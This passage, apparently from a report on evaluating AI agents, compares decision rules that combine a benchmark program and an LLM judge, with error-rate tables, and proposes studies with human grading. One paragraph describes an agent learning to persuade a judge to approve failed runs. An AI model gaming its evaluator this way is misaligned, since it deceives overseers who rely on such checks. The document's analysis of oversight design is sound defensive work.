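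The choice of who decides can matter as much as the choice of judge. The next table combines two graders from Im's customer-service study, the benchmark's program and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy (30% false accepts and 23% false rejects). It shows what would happen if their errors were independent, people settled disagreements perfectly and 57% of runs succeeded, as in Im's data:

| Who decides | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Runs that people review |
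|---|---|---|---|
| The program; the judge only advises | 16% | 20% | None |
| Both must pass the run | 5% | 38% | None |
| People settle disagreements | 5% | 5% | 35% |

The veto prevents about two-thirds of the program's false accepts but nearly doubles the false rejects. Sending disagreements to people reduces both kinds of error, but requires them to review about a third of the runs. If the program and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, more failures will get past both, and people will see fewer of the cases that need review.

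A judge that can only veto runs is also harder to exploit than one that can approve them. An agent that learns to persuade the judge gains nothing if the program still fails the run, but it can gain when the program passes the run by mistake, because only the judge could then have rejected it.

### What a comparison group would add

These reports show that certain failures occur in real systems, but they are weaker evidence on whether another design would have done better. Wahi counts the changes that one system stopped and leaves the comparison with a control system to a companion paper. On the largest set of tests, none of the safeguards intervened, so a simpler system might have done just as well there. Rohlfs and colleagues compared old and new judges on the same cases, which is stronger evidence, but the rise in precision from 0.6% to 49% combines the effects of all three changes.

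A team could test Wahi's design by starting two optimisers from the same instructions and letting a judge alone approve the edits in one of them. People would then grade the resulting agents on new cases. Wang and Kong's small comparison of gates came closer to this test, but it did not include human grading.

For MagicSchool, the old and new judges could grade the same live responses, and people could label a random sample. The sample would have to include responses that neither judge flagged, or it might leave out failures that both missed. If one in 1,000 of those responses contained a failure, people would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
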